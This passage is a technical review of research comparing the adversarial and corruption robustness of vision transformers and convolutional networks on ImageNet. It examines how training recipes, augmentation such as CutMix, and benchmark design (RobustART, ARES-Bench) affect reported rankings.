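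### How the Texture Patch Attack works

*PatchAttack* (Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Texture Patch Attack, which covers small squares of an image with texture typical of some other class, such as a leopard's coat. Only the pixels inside the squares change, and the total area is limited, but those pixels can take any value, so the changes are plainly visible. The attack is black-box, meaning it needs the network's output scores but not its weights or gradients.

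The attacker first builds a dictionary of textures. Yang and colleagues ran ImageNet training images through VGG19, an older convolutional network, and masked out the regions that mattered little to its classification. They used the correlations between VGG19's filter responses to describe the texture of the remaining regions, grouped these descriptions into 30 clusters per class, and generated one texture image for each cluster.

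To attack an image, a small reinforcement-learning agent tries combinations of a patch position, a texture and a crop of that texture. Its reward rises as the network's score for the correct class falls. If the network still labels the image correctly with the best patch in place, another agent adds a second patch, and so on up to a fixed number.

Bai and colleagues allowed four patches covering at most 10% of the image, and counted any wrong label as a success. Their version of the attack seems to have been fairly weak. In the original tests by Yang and colleagues, four patches of 4% each reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy from 72.8% to 0.3%, whereas Bai and colleagues' ResNet-50 kept 19.7%. The tighter area limit probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because Yang and colleagues also reached 0.3% with patches of 2% each, which covered only 3.1% of the image on average. A more thorough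 search would probably lower all the scores below, perhaps by different amounts for the two networks.

Another possible problem is that the textures come from a convolutional network, and every network that Yang and colleagues attacked was also convolutional. If the textures work less well on transformers, the attack makes DeiT-S look more robust than it is.

### CutMix and the 28-point gap

ResNet-50 kept 19.7% accuracy under the attack and DeiT-S kept 47.7% when each was trained with its usual recipe. Bai and colleagues suspected that the gap came from the heavy augmentation used only for DeiT-S, so they retrained ResNet-50 with every combination of RandAugment, MixUp and CutMix.

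| Network | Heavy augmentation | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under Texture Patch Attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 76.9 | 19.7 |
| ResNet-50 | RandAugment | 77.5 | 24.3 |
| ResNet-50 | MixUp | 75.9 | 31.5 |
| ResNet-50 | CutMix | 77.2 | 49.1 |
| ResNet-50 | RandAugment, MixUp | 75.7 | 31.7 |
| ResNet-50 | RandAugment, CutMix | 76.7 | 52.4 |
| ResNet-50 | MixUp, CutMix | 77.1 | 39.8 |
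| ResNet-50 | All three | 76.4 | 48.6 |
| DeiT-S | All three | 76.8 | 47.7 |

CutMix alone adds 29.4 points, slightly more than the whole gap. The likely reason is how closely it resembles the attack. When CutMix pastes a rectangle from image B into image A, it also mixes their labels by area. If the rectangle covers a share $r$ of the result, the training label is

$$y = (1-r)\,y_A + r\,y_B .$$

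The Texture Patch Attack also pastes in squares that look like another class. When the squares cover 10% of the image, CutMix would still give the original class 90% of the label's weight, and that class is the answer the attacker is trying to prevent. A network trained with CutMix has in effect trained on a version of the attack with randomly chosen patches. MixUp and RandAugment alter the whole image, so they resemble the attack less, and on their own they add only 11.8 and 4.6 points.

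DeiT-S had trained on images much like the attacked ones and ResNet-50 had not, so the 28-point gap in the first result can't simply be credited to self-attention, which might help by giving an odd patch little weight. When both networks train with all three augmentations, they score 48.6% and 47.7%, close enough that another training run might reverse the order.

Architecture may still contribute to the transformer's score. Bai and colleagues don't report results for a DeiT-S trained without CutMix, and such a model might already have some of the resistance that ResNet-50 has to learn from its training images.

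The best ResNet-50, trained with RandAugment and CutMix, reached 52.4%. It also beat DeiT-S under a stronger attack with ten patches, 34.5% to 28.9%. These leads are weak evidence for convolution because this ResNet-50 was the best of eight augmentation settings, while DeiT-S had only one. Adding MixUp to CutMix lowered ResNet-50's score by 9.3 points, or by 3.8 when RandAugment was also used, so DeiT-S might well improve without MixUp too.

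The training recipes probably still differed in their optimizers. For the tests on shifted images, Bai and colleagues used the same combinations of augmentations and trained ResNet-50 with SGD and a cosine schedule. The clean accuracies of those networks exactly match the ones in the table. If the networks are the same in both tests, ResNet-50 matched DeiT-S on patches while keeping its own optimizer, as it did when the two tied under adversarial training.

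### Patches made with gradients

Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, matched the networks more strictly and found one clearly more robust than the other. They trained ResNet-50 with exactly the settings that the designers of DeiT-S had used, so both networks were trained with CutMix. Their white-box attack replaced one of the transformer's 196 patches, about 0.5% of the image, with random noise, then adjusted the noise over 10,000 gradient steps to raise the loss. Among images that both networks classified correctly before the attack, they measured the share that each network got wrong under attack, called the fooling rate.

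One such patch fooled DeiT-S on 61.5% of images and ResNet-50 on 30.6%. With two patches, the rates were 95.4% and 59.3%. Part of the difference comes from aligning the patch with the transformer's grid. When Gu and colleagues placed the patch at random positions, the rate for DeiT-S fell to 47.9%, but they still found the transformer more vulnerable.

They attribute this to self-attention. The attention weights add up to one, so a patch with a very high score takes weight away from all the others, and gradient steps can find such a patch. Results from two other architectures support this explanation. MLP-Mixer, which cuts the image into patches but has no attention, had a fooling rate of 31.4%, close to ResNet-50's. Swin, whose attention stays within local windows, was about as robust as the convolutional networks. Flattening the softmax in DeiT, which makes it harder for one patch to dominate,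 also made the network harder to fool.

Adversarial training doesn't necessarily remove the weakness. In *Patch-Fool* (2022), a smaller DeiT was still more vulnerable to optimized patches than ResNet-18 after both had trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. The near-tie that Bai and colleagues found therefore applies to patches of ready-made texture and shouldn't be generalized to all patch attacks.

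The ranking reversed again when Gu and colleagues damaged patches with ordinary corruptions like noise and blur. With 96 of the 196 patches corrupted, DeiT-S misclassified 7.4% of the images and ResNet-50 18.2%. With the whole image corrupted, the rates were 38.9% and 49.8%. Attention maps suggest that the transformer gives little weight to patches with ordinary corruptions, though an attacker can design a patch that draws its attention.

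### Naturally shifted images

DeiT-S has a similar advantage in Bai and colleagues' tests on shifted images, which differ from the training data but were not optimized against the network being tested. ImageNet-A contains difficult real photographs. ImageNet-C applies common corruptions at several strengths. Its score, the mean corruption error, is the network's error relative to an older network's, averaged over the kinds of corruption, so lower is better.

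| Network and recipe | ImageNet-A accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C mean corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, usual recipe | 3.2 | 57.9 |
| ResNet-50, fully aligned with DeiT-S | 4.5 | 55.6 |
| ResNet-50, best recipe found | 6.3 | 52.3 |
| DeiT-S | 12.2 | 48.0 |

The fully aligned ResNet-50, trained with the transformer's optimizer, schedule and all three augmentations, reached 76.3% clean accuracy. Alignment closed only 1.3 points of the 9-point gap on ImageNet-A and 2.3 points of the 9.9-point gap on ImageNet-C. Evidently, matching the training recipe can remove one gap between two networks while leaving another almost intact.

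Bai and colleagues then chose the training recipe that worked best for ResNet-50 on shifted images, which was SGD with a cosine schedule, RandAugment and MixUp, but DeiT-S still did better. Under the Texture Patch Attack, the same two augmentations gave ResNet-50 only 31.7% accuracy, about 21 points below the best pair on that test, so the best recipe for ResNet-50 depends on the test.

They also tried distillation, which trains a student network to reproduce a teacher's output probabilities. A ResNet-50 taught by DeiT-S reached only 5.2% on ImageNet-A. A DeiT-S taught by the fully aligned ResNet-50 reached 10.9%, more than twice its teacher's score. They concluded that the transformer's advantage comes from its architecture and credited its self-attention-like design.

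In *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022), two of whom had worked on the earlier study, helped to overturn its conclusion about self-attention. They trained every network of about the size of ResNet-50 and DeiT-S on the same 300-epoch DeiT recipe. The standard ResNet-50 had a mean corruption error of 51.2, against 42.8 for DeiT-S. They then built four ResNet variants with an opening layer that cuts the image into 16×16 patches, larger filters, and fewer activation and normalization layers. These variants used no attention and needed about as much computation as DeiT-S, but had lower errors, between 40.9 and 42.3. They also beat DeiT-S on sketches, artistic renditions and images with altered textures.

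The leads on ImageNet-C are small, and Wang and colleagues used these same benchmarks to choose among many convolutional designs while leaving DeiT-S unchanged. But the redesign closed a gap of more than 8 points without self-attention, and repeated training runs gave similar results. In a repeat of the distillation test, the redesigned students beat DeiT-S, but the same designs had already beaten it without a teacher.

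Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, object to aligning training recipes. They argue that cutting DeiT to 100 epochs and removing some of its regularization made it underperform, which limits what a practitioner can learn from the comparison. They instead took public checkpoints, each with its own recipe and most with pretraining on ImageNet-21k. On ImageNet-A, the convolutional ConvNeXt-B scored 52.6%, while the similarly sized transformers Swin-B and ViT-B/16 scored 49.7% and 24.2%. Without the extra pretraining, ConvNeXt-B still scored higher than Swin-B, 35.8% to 34.4%. Across all their tests, which also covered how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy, they found no consistent winner. This design can't separate the effects of architecture and training, but the results show that strong convolutional networks can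 perform as well as transformers on shifted images.

ImageNet-A is the exception in Wang and colleagues' results. Their redesigned networks scored 11.8% to 14.0% on it, against 19.9% for DeiT-S. This benchmark may deserve less weight because, as Pinto and colleagues note, its makers selected the photographs to produce low accuracy on ResNets. The scores also depend heavily on how the tester resizes and crops the images. With standard preprocessing, a ResNet-50 variant pretrained on ImageNet-21k scored 11.0%, far behind ViT-B/16. With the preprocessing recommended for each network, the ResNet variant scored 26.9% and ViT-B/16 scored 23.3%, without any retraining.

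## Two large benchmarks that rank transformers first: RobustART and ARES-Bench

The studies described so far retrained only a few networks of each kind. Two benchmarks, RobustART and ARES-Bench, compared dozens, and both reported that transformers are more robust. In RobustART, the transformers' lead comes mainly from networks with ordinary training, attacked at a budget of half a brightness step. In ARES-Bench, it comes from adversarially trained networks attacked at the usual budget of 4/255, and it nearly vanishes when transformers are compared with a ConvNeXt instead of a ResNet.

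### What RobustART held equal

Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *Robust ART*, trained 49 published architectures on ImageNet-1k. The convolutional networks ranged from lightweight MobileNets to very wide ResNets. The transformers were ViT, DeiT, Swin and ViTAE, a hybrid that borrows properties of convolutional networks. The study also included two sizes of MLP-Mixer. The researchers concluded that, with comparable sizes and aligned training, transformers resist adversarial attacks best, followed by MLP-Mixers and then convolutional networks.

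All 49 networks trained for 100 epochs on a cosine learning-rate schedule with a batch size of 512. They used only the light data augmentation usual for ResNets, without RandAugment, MixUp or CutMix. They also used label smoothing, which moves a little of each label's weight from the correct class to the others.

Tang and colleagues trained the convolutional networks with SGD, and the transformers and MLP-Mixers with AdamW, a much smaller learning rate and a stronger weight decay. Their reason was that SGD makes transformers fail to train. This slightly overstates the problem, since Bai and colleagues trained DeiT-S adversarially with SGD, though with worse results. Still, the two families' training was more alike here than in the comparison where Bai and colleagues found a tie, because there the augmentation differed as well.

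The $\ell_\infty$ attacks used budgets of 0.5/255, 2/255 and 8/255. The score is not quite robust accuracy, because it counts only the images that a network classified correctly before the attack:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{images correct both before and after the attack}}{\text{images correct before the attack}} .$$

Multiplying the score by clean accuracy gives robust accuracy. The difference between the two measures matters because, under the aligned recipe, clean accuracy was 66.7% for ViT-B/16 and 76.3% for ResNet-50. If both networks classified the same number of attacked images correctly, ViT-B/16's score would be about 14% higher in relative terms, only because it classified fewer clean images correctly.

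### Transformers lead at half a brightness step

The five best networks under AutoAttack are all transformers: ViTAE-S, ViT-B/32, DeiT-B, ViT-B/16 and the tiny version of ViTAE, in that order. There is also no convolutional network in the top five on the worst-case score, which counts an image only if the network withstands every attack in the benchmark at that budget.

Tang and colleagues publish most individual scores as points on scatter plots, but their text and tables contain enough numbers to check whether the transformer's lead depends on their unusual score. At the smallest budgets, ViT-B/16 has a worst-case score of 22.3%, and WRN-101-2, a wide ResNet with about 127 million parameters to the transformer's 86 million, has 9.6%. In robust accuracy, ViT-B/16 has 14.8%, while the wide ResNet can't exceed 9.6% whatever its clean accuracy. The transformer therefore still leads in robust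 accuracy, though by less than the unusual score suggests.

That wide ResNet is well ahead of RepVGG-B3, another convolutional network with almost the same size and clean accuracy. It scores 9.6% in the worst case, compared with 4.1% for RepVGG-B3, and 36.6% compared with 23.7% under PGD at 0.5/255. Some convolutional networks differ from one another in robustness about as much as some differ from transformers.

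The closest matches in size are between DeiT-S and DeiT-B and the two versions of ResNeXt, a ResNet variant that splits its convolutions into groups. DeiT is more robust under PGD at 0.5/255, but ResNeXt is more robust at 2/255. Tang and colleagues report this reversal as a reason to test with many kinds of attack, but they give their headline ranking without specifying a perturbation size.

The result at 2/255 isn't strong evidence for ResNeXt either. Networks with ordinary training have almost no robustness left to compare at that budget, where ViT-B/16 has a worst-case score of 0.06%. PGD also seems unreliable there. Label smoothing alone raised the PGD score of MLP-Mixer-B/16 from 0.2% to 8.3%, yet the same design, trained with label smoothing, has a worst-case score of only 0.1%. The worst-case test includes $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks, which could explain some of the difference. But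 label smoothing, which every network in the ranking used, may also just have made the gradients less useful to PGD.

Swin is a transformer that doesn't fit the ranking. Tang and colleagues found that its robustness resembled that of convolutional networks, in that it did better than ViT on natural corruptions and worse under attack. They suspect the cause is its local attention windows and its hierarchical layout, in which the grid of positions shrinks from stage to stage as in a ResNet. If they are right, self-attention alone doesn't give a network the transformers' advantage.

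### Adversarial training in RobustART

Tang and colleagues adversarially trained only six of the architectures, using 20 PGD steps and a perturbation budget of 8/255. Clean accuracy fell from 76.3% to 57.8% for ResNet-50 and from 66.6% to 60.1% for ViT-B/16. They report that robustness rose more for the transformer and the MLP-Mixer than for the convolutional networks, and conclude that adversarial training suits the first two better.

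The largest convolutional network among these six, ResNet-50, has less than a third as many parameters as ViT-B/16. Bai and colleagues criticized the same mismatch in the early studies. Part of the reason ViT-B/16 lost less clean accuracy is that the aligned recipe had already left it well below the accuracy it can reach.

A second experiment used equal numbers of clean and perturbed images in each batch. For ViT-B/16, with training perturbations of 16/255, clean accuracy rose from 66.7% to 70.0%, and the worst-case score at the middle budgets rose from 0.1% to 22.3%. Convolutional networks trained this way lost clean accuracy. The transformer's gain on clean images is surprising, and probably occurred because the perturbed images made up for missing augmentation. When Tang and colleagues instead used the full DeiT recipe, with training perturbations of only 0.5/255, clean accuracy fell from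 75.1% to 74.7%.

ViT-B/16 failed to converge when trained with the full DeiT recipe on only perturbed images. Bai and colleagues had the same problem with DeiT-S before they added the augmentation warm-up.

### Robustness curves and the choice of budget

In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) built ARES-Bench partly because they did not trust comparisons made at a single perturbation budget. They tested 55 ImageNet models and plotted a robustness curve for each, showing accuracy against perturbation budget.

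To draw the curve, let $\epsilon^*(x)$ be the smallest budget at which the attack makes the network misclassify image $x$. It is zero for an image that the network already gets wrong. For $N$ test images, accuracy at budget $\epsilon$ is

$$\rho(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\epsilon^*(x_i) > \epsilon\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The curve starts at clean accuracy and falls as the budget grows. Liu and colleagues found $\epsilon^*$ by binary search. If the attack succeeds at one budget they try a smaller one, and if it fails they try a larger one, until the threshold is pinned down. Each image therefore needs several runs of the attack. The cost of the attacks is why they used 1,000 images instead of the full 50,000.

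Some of the same researchers had already used this method in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019). *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends extending the curve until accuracy reaches zero, which is a good check on the attack because an attacker with an unlimited budget should always succeed. But *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) surveyed 22 conference papers and found that 12 gave results for only one budget. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) still argues for reporting the whole curve.

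Accuracy at a single perturbation size isn't always enough to compare two networks, because their ranking can change with the size. In ARES-Bench, an adversarially trained ResNet-152 had 46.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, while an older version, trained against larger perturbations, had 41.0%. At 8/255 the older version was ahead. Each network did better near the perturbation size it was trained against. ARES-Bench lists the older version's training budget as 16/255 in the main text and 8/255 in the appendix.

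Liu and colleagues say that differing budgets also explain why earlier studies disagreed about transformers. RobustART found them more robust than convolutional networks, while Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, found that they offer no additional security.

Mahmood and colleagues attacked ImageNet models with a budget of 0.062, or about 16/255, which is 32 times RobustART's smallest budget of 0.5/255. All the networks they tested, both transformer and convolutional, had ordinary training and 0.0% accuracy under PGD. This is good evidence that none of them is safe at 16/255, but it doesn't show that they are equally robust at 0.5/255, so the result is compatible with RobustART's ranking.

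The budget is probably only part of the explanation, though. The transformers that Mahmood and colleagues attacked were pretrained on larger image collections, and RobustART's were not. Tang and colleagues attribute the earlier disagreements mostly to training, because many studies used heavy augmentation for transformers but not for convolutional networks. Bhojanapalli and colleagues had also seen a transformer's lead disappear with more pretraining data, even though the attack stayed the same. A curve avoids the arbitrary choice of a single budget, but it doesn't control for differences in training.

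For ordinarily trained networks, the ARES-Bench curves mostly agree with RobustART. ViT resisted large perturbations best. Swin-B and two other transformers had high clean accuracy but lost it faster as the perturbation budget grew. Liu and colleagues warn that these results hold only for ordinary training, and their adversarially trained models support this, since Swin ranks first among them.

### The adversarially trained pairs in ARES-Bench

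Liu and colleagues used the same attack, three PGD steps at 4/255, for all their adversarial training. Swin, ViT and ConvNeXt also shared all other training settings: AdamW, 300 epochs, a cosine schedule, RandAugment, MixUp, Random Erasing, label smoothing and a running average of the weights. Some of these settings did not suit the ResNets, so they trained those with SGD for 95 epochs and cut the learning rate in steps, but kept the other settings the same.

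| Network | Parameters (millions) | Optimizer and epochs | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy at 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 24 | SGD, 95 | 67.0 | 34.1 |
| ViT-S | 21 | AdamW, 300 | 70.7 | 43.7 |
| ResNet-101 | 42 | SGD, 95 | 71.0 | 42.2 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 48 | AdamW, 300 | 77.3 | 54.3 |
| Swin-S | 47 | AdamW, 300 | 76.6 | 55.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 84 | AdamW, 300 | 77.2 | 56.8 |
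| Swin-B | 84 | AdamW, 300 | 76.6 | 57.3 |
| ViT-B | 83 | AdamW, 300 | 74.7 | 49.7 |

In their introduction, Liu and colleagues write that adversarial training works "much better" on transformers than on convolutional networks. The comparisons with ResNets support this. ViT-S, the same network as DeiT-S, leads ResNet-50 by 9.6 points, and Swin-S leads ResNet-101 by 13.4. But Swin leads ConvNeXt by only 1.3 points at the smaller size and 0.5 at the larger, and ConvNeXt-B leads ViT-B by 7.1. Liu and colleagues later describe convolutional networks as competitive, "albeit slightly worse", which fits the table much better.

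So the general claim does depend on the older ResNets, which were trained with a different recipe and for less than a third of the epochs. There are also signs that this recipe wasn't very good. ARES-Bench includes public checkpoints of ResNet-50 and Wide-ResNet-50 models that another group adversarially trained. These scored 36.9% and 41.7%, while the same designs trained by Liu and colleagues scored 34.1% and 39.3%. Each difference is only slightly larger than the sampling error on 1,000 images, but the other group's model scored higher both times.

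The activation function may matter more. Bai and colleagues' ResNet-50 gained nine points when they switched it to GELU, which is about the size of the gap between ResNet-50 and ViT-S here. However, they trained with a one-step attack instead of the three-step attack used here. Liu and colleagues do not report trying GELU in a ResNet.

The ResNet design can also be improved. *Robust Principles* (2023) describes redesigned ResNets that gain 4 to 9 points over existing convolutional networks and transformers under the same fast adversarial training method. The redesigned ResNet-50 was more robust than a standard WRN-101-2 with almost five times as many parameters. A redesigned wide ResNet also beat XCiT-L12, a transformer of the same size, even though the transformer had a specially optimized training recipe. A weak score for the standard ResNet-50 is therefore poor evidence about convolutional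 networks in general.

### Swin-B against ConvNeXt-B

The most closely matched pair in the benchmark is Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B, which have the same size, recipe and training attack. Swin-B leads by 0.5 points, or five images out of 1,000. If the two networks had been tested on separate samples, the standard error of such a difference would be about 2.2 points.

Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, retested both models on 5,000 images and added two threat models that neither was trained against.

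| Accuracy (%) | ConvNeXt-B | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|
| On unaltered images | 76.02 | 76.16 |
| Under AutoAttack, $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 55.82 | 56.16 |
| Under AutoAttack, $\ell_2$, budget 2 | 44.68 | 47.86 |
| Under AutoAttack, $\ell_1$, budget 75 | 21.23 | 23.91 |

The $\ell_\infty$ gap between Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B is now 0.34 points, or 17 images, with a standard error of about one point by the same formula, so the two models are tied. Training differences can easily matter more than this gap. Singh and colleagues list another Swin-B, which a different group trained for 90 epochs with the same number of attack steps, at 48.10%, 8 points below the first. Singh and colleagues also trained a ConvNeXt-B with a convolutional stem, which reached 56.28%, just above the first Swin-B.

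The evidence for the transformer is stronger in the $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ results. Its leads of 3.2 and 2.7 points are each about three standard errors, so another sample of images would probably not erase them. They may still reflect chance in training, since there is only one model of each kind. Swin-L also leads ConvNeXt-L in ARES-Bench, by 62.3% to 60.1% at 4/255, so Swin is ahead at all three sizes. A small real advantage for Swin is plausible, but it would be far smaller than the ten-point gaps over ResNets.

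Liu and colleagues give two explanations for the ranking that are hard to reconcile. In the introduction, they attribute Swin's lead to its hierarchical layout combined with self-attention, which they think lets adversarial training concentrate on global features. In the conclusion, they write that modern design choices are essential to robustness "rather than the self-attention mechanism", and they name patch-based input, larger filters, and fewer activation and normalization layers.

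Global attention is unlikely to explain the ranking, because ViT-B has it and scores 7.6 points lower than Swin-B, which has only local attention. Hierarchy fits better, since Swin and ConvNeXt both have it and ViT doesn't. The features listed in the conclusion don't easily explain ViT-B's lower score either, because it also cuts its input into patches and has few activation layers. ResNets lack most of the listed features, but they also had a different optimizer and a shorter training schedule. Liu and colleagues didn't add or remove these features one at a time, so their experiments can't show which of them matter.

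Their frequency analysis doesn't settle it either. They removed fine detail from images and measured how much detail each network needed to classify them correctly. Adversarially trained networks needed less than ordinary ones, which suggests that they rely more on coarse shapes. But among the adversarially trained networks, ViT-B needed slightly less detail than the more robust Swin-B, and ResNet-50 needed less than XCiT-L, which was 15 points more robust.

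### Handicaps and unequal effort

Liu and colleagues object that RobustART's aligned settings worsened performance, so its models were not the best of their kind. ViT-B/16 had 66.7% clean accuracy with the aligned recipe, compared with 75.1% with the DeiT recipe. ResNet-50 reached 76.3% with the aligned recipe, close to its usual level. Apart from the optimizer and its settings, the aligned recipe for transformers was much like the usual one for a ResNet.

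This handicap probably changed one of RobustART's rankings. Tang and colleagues ranked convolutional networks first on natural corruptions. On their ImageNet-C score, where higher is better, ResNet-50 had 41.4 and ViT-B/16 had 30.0, but ViT-B/16 reached 41.5 when trained with the DeiT recipe.

The choice of recipe affected the adversarial ranking much less. ViT-B/16's worst-case score at the smallest budgets was 22.3% with the aligned recipe and 18.7% with the DeiT recipe, or 14.8% and 14.0% of all images. Because the transformers ranked first, the result would be in doubt if the training had put the convolutional networks at a disadvantage, and it did so for some of the lightweight ones. Switching MobileNetV3 from SGD to AdamW raised its PGD score from 11.4% to 21.6%. For ResNet-50 and RegNetX, however, AdamW lowered robustness in most tests, so the choice of SGD doesn't explain why those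 two families trailed.

The ARES-Bench comparison between Swin and ResNet favors Swin because it compares a tuned network with a largely untuned one. Liu and colleagues chose their augmentation and regularization through a series of trials on Swin-S, which raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.7% to 55.6%. MixUp alone contributed 5.2 points. They left ResNets out of these trials because some of the techniques did not suit them, and they report no similar search for a recipe that suits ResNets.

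ConvNeXt was trained with the recipe that had worked best for Swin-S, without a separate search for its own best settings. That makes its near-tie with Swin-B more impressive. It also leaves the order of the two open, since a few tuning trials could easily raise ConvNeXt's score by more than the third of a point between them.

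## A recipe tuned for transformers and applied to a convolutional network

In Bai and colleagues' comparison, DeiT-S and ResNet-50 both scored about 35.5% under AutoAttack. Debenedetti and colleagues suspected that transformers could do better with settings chosen for adversarial training, and searched for them systematically. Their recipe raised DeiT-S to 37.9% and a newer transformer, XCiT-S12, to 41.8%. They present these results as a case for transformers, although ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network of similar size, scored higher than both, at 44.4%, when they trained it with the same recipe.

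### The search on 100 classes

In *XCiT*, El-Nouby, Touvron and colleagues (2021) trained XCiT-S12, which has 26 million parameters, to 82.0% clean accuracy on ImageNet, well above the usual ResNet-50. When Debenedetti and colleagues trained it adversarially with its customary recipe, its accuracy under AutoAttack was only 28.70%, about 7 points below that of the GELU ResNet-50 from Bai and colleagues. That recipe, which most later transformers borrowed from DeiT, combines AdamW with heavy augmentation (MixUp, CutMix, RandAugment and Random Erasing) and a weight decay of 0.05. Weight decay discourages large weights by shrinking every weight slightly toward zero at each training step.

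A search on all of ImageNet would have taken too much compute, so they used 100 randomly chosen classes and measured robust accuracy with the first of AutoAttack's four attacks. They trained 32 models in total, a few of them to choose a transformer design. With the usual recipe, DeiT-S reached 33.3% on the 100 classes, a related design called CaiT 35.8%, and XCiT-S12 54.8%, so they chose XCiT. They ran the rest of the search on its smallest version, XCiT-N12, which has 3 million parameters.

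The first setting they tried was epsilon warm-up, which raises the perturbation budget linearly from near zero to 4/255 over the first epochs, so the network begins with almost unaltered images. Bai and colleagues had gradually raised the augmentation strength instead. A 20-epoch warm-up worked best and raised robust accuracy from 30.5% to 34.9%.

They then tested all sixteen combinations of the four heavy augmentations, always keeping random crops, mirror images and colour changes. Robust accuracy was 35.4% with all four and 39.2% with none, and clean accuracy was about 10 points higher with none. Random Erasing alone did as well as using none. CutMix alone did about 3 points worse, even though it had protected ResNet-50 well against texture patches, and the two worst combinations both included CutMix and RandAugment.

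The last setting was weight decay. A value of 0.5, ten times the usual one, gave 42.0%, while the other six values gave 38.7% to 40.9%. Debenedetti and colleagues think the stronger decay helps because it replaces some of the regularization lost by removing the heavy augmentation.

The final recipe has a ten-epoch epsilon warm-up, only basic augmentation, and a weight decay of 0.5. The warm-up was halved because an epoch on the full dataset contains about ten times as many images.

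### Gains on the full dataset

On full ImageNet, Debenedetti and colleagues trained XCiT-S12 for 110 epochs against a single-step attack at 4/255. They added the three changes one after another and tested each version with AutoAttack on 5,000 validation images.

| XCiT-S12 training | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Customary recipe | 71.68 | 28.70 |
| With epsilon warm-up | 71.98 | 29.36 |
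| Also without heavy augmentation | 71.70 | 38.78 |
| Also with weight decay of 0.5 | 72.34 | 41.78 |

Removing the heavy augmentation accounts for 9.4 of the 13.1 points. The warm-up adds only 0.7, which is less than the sampling error of about one point for a difference on 5,000 images. The network became more robust without losing clean accuracy.

The order of the changes matters, because a setting that helps after the others may do nothing without them. For example, Singh and colleagues later tried a weight decay of 0.5 with heavy augmentation, starting from networks with ordinary pretraining. Compared with 0.05, it cut a small ViT from 44.0% to 37.2% and a ConvNeXt-T from 47.5% to 27.5%. The high value evidently suits the light recipe and isn't a safe default for others.

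The advice against heavy augmentation does not always hold, either. MixUp helped Swin-S in ARES-Bench, and Singh and colleagues found that heavy augmentation can help when training starts from a pretrained model. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) reports that transformers need pretraining and SGD for adversarial training, but Debenedetti and colleagues used neither. Singh and colleagues point out that the 2022 paper's experiments covered only CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet.

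Good evidence supports the broader claim that adversarial training needs different settings from ordinary training. In ordinary training, the light recipe lowered XCiT-S12's clean accuracy from 80.5% to 79.0% and DeiT-S's from 74.6% to 73.4%, so a researcher tuning only for clean accuracy would have kept the heavy augmentation.

Debenedetti and colleagues also checked that AutoAttack works properly on XCiT. Accuracy fell steadily to about zero as they raised the perturbation budget to 16/255, and Square Attack did not fool the model on any image that had survived the gradient-based attacks. Uninformative gradients therefore probably don't explain the high scores.

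### DeiT-S against a ResNet-50 that nobody retuned

DeiT-S reached 32.70% with the customary recipe and 37.90% with the light one. The customary recipe's success was surprising, since training had collapsed when Bai and colleagues used it with the same model. Debenedetti and colleagues suspect their run succeeded because they raised the learning rate gradually over ten epochs instead of five.

The 37.90% is 2.4 points above the GELU ResNet-50's 35.51%, though the ResNet's clean accuracy is slightly higher, at 67.4% against 66.8%. The comparison mixes two test sets, because Bai and colleagues used all 50,000 validation images. Singh and colleagues tested the released models on the same 5,000 images and got 35.54% for the ResNet, 36.56% for the DeiT-S from Bai and colleagues, and 37.88% for the DeiT-S with the light recipe. On those images, the light recipe's DeiT-S still leads the ResNet-50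 by 2.3 points, but it leads the earlier DeiT-S by only 1.3 points, not much more than the sampling error.

Debenedetti and colleagues took the ResNet-50 figure from Bai and colleagues and didn't look for a better recipe for that network. In the earlier study, the last adjustment was made to ResNet-50, which drew level with DeiT-S once it used GELU. In the later study, the transformers benefited from more than twenty trial runs, while ResNet-50 kept its old settings. Tuning now favored the transformers instead, and their lead of 2.3 points is small enough for that to matter.

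It's hard to say how much ResNet-50 would gain from the same effort. Removing heavy augmentation helped XCiT-S12 most, but ResNet-50 was already trained without it. Debenedetti and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that gradually strengthening the attack doesn't help ResNets. Using more attack steps looks more promising. Singh and colleagues list another group's ReLU ResNet-50, trained with three steps, at 33.18%. The ReLU ResNet-50 from Bai and colleagues, trained with one step, reached 26.41%. The two groups' training may have differed in other ways, but a gap of nearly 7 points suggests that the ResNet-50 recipe had room for improvement.

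The experiments at 8/255 are an example of the unequal effort. Training XCiT-S12 with a single-step attack at this budget led to label leaking, in which the network learns to read the correct label from the perturbation. Debenedetti and colleagues switched to a two-step attack, and XCiT-S12 reached 25.00%. They trained the GELU ResNet-50 with the setup from Bai and colleagues, and it reached 17.14%, below the 19.72% that another group's ReLU version reached. This strongly suggests that the setup didn't suit the larger budget, but they report no attempt to fix it and used the ReLU network in their later experiments.

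### ConvNeXt-T with the same recipe

Debenedetti and colleagues also tried the light recipe on ConvNeXt-T and on PoolFormer-M12, which has a transformer's layout but averages neighbouring positions instead of using attention. They repeated the experiment with training and test attacks limited to an $\ell_2$ norm of 3.0. The figures below are accuracies under AutoAttack.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | $\ell_\infty$, customary recipe (%) | $\ell_\infty$, light recipe (%) | $\ell_2$, customary recipe (%) | $\ell_2$, light recipe (%) |
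|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 29 | 0.08 (collapsed) | 44.44 | Collapsed | 41.44 |
| XCiT-S12 | 26 | 28.70 | 41.78 | 29.38 | 39.94 |
| DeiT-S | 22 | 32.70 | 37.90 | 31.10 | 36.20 |
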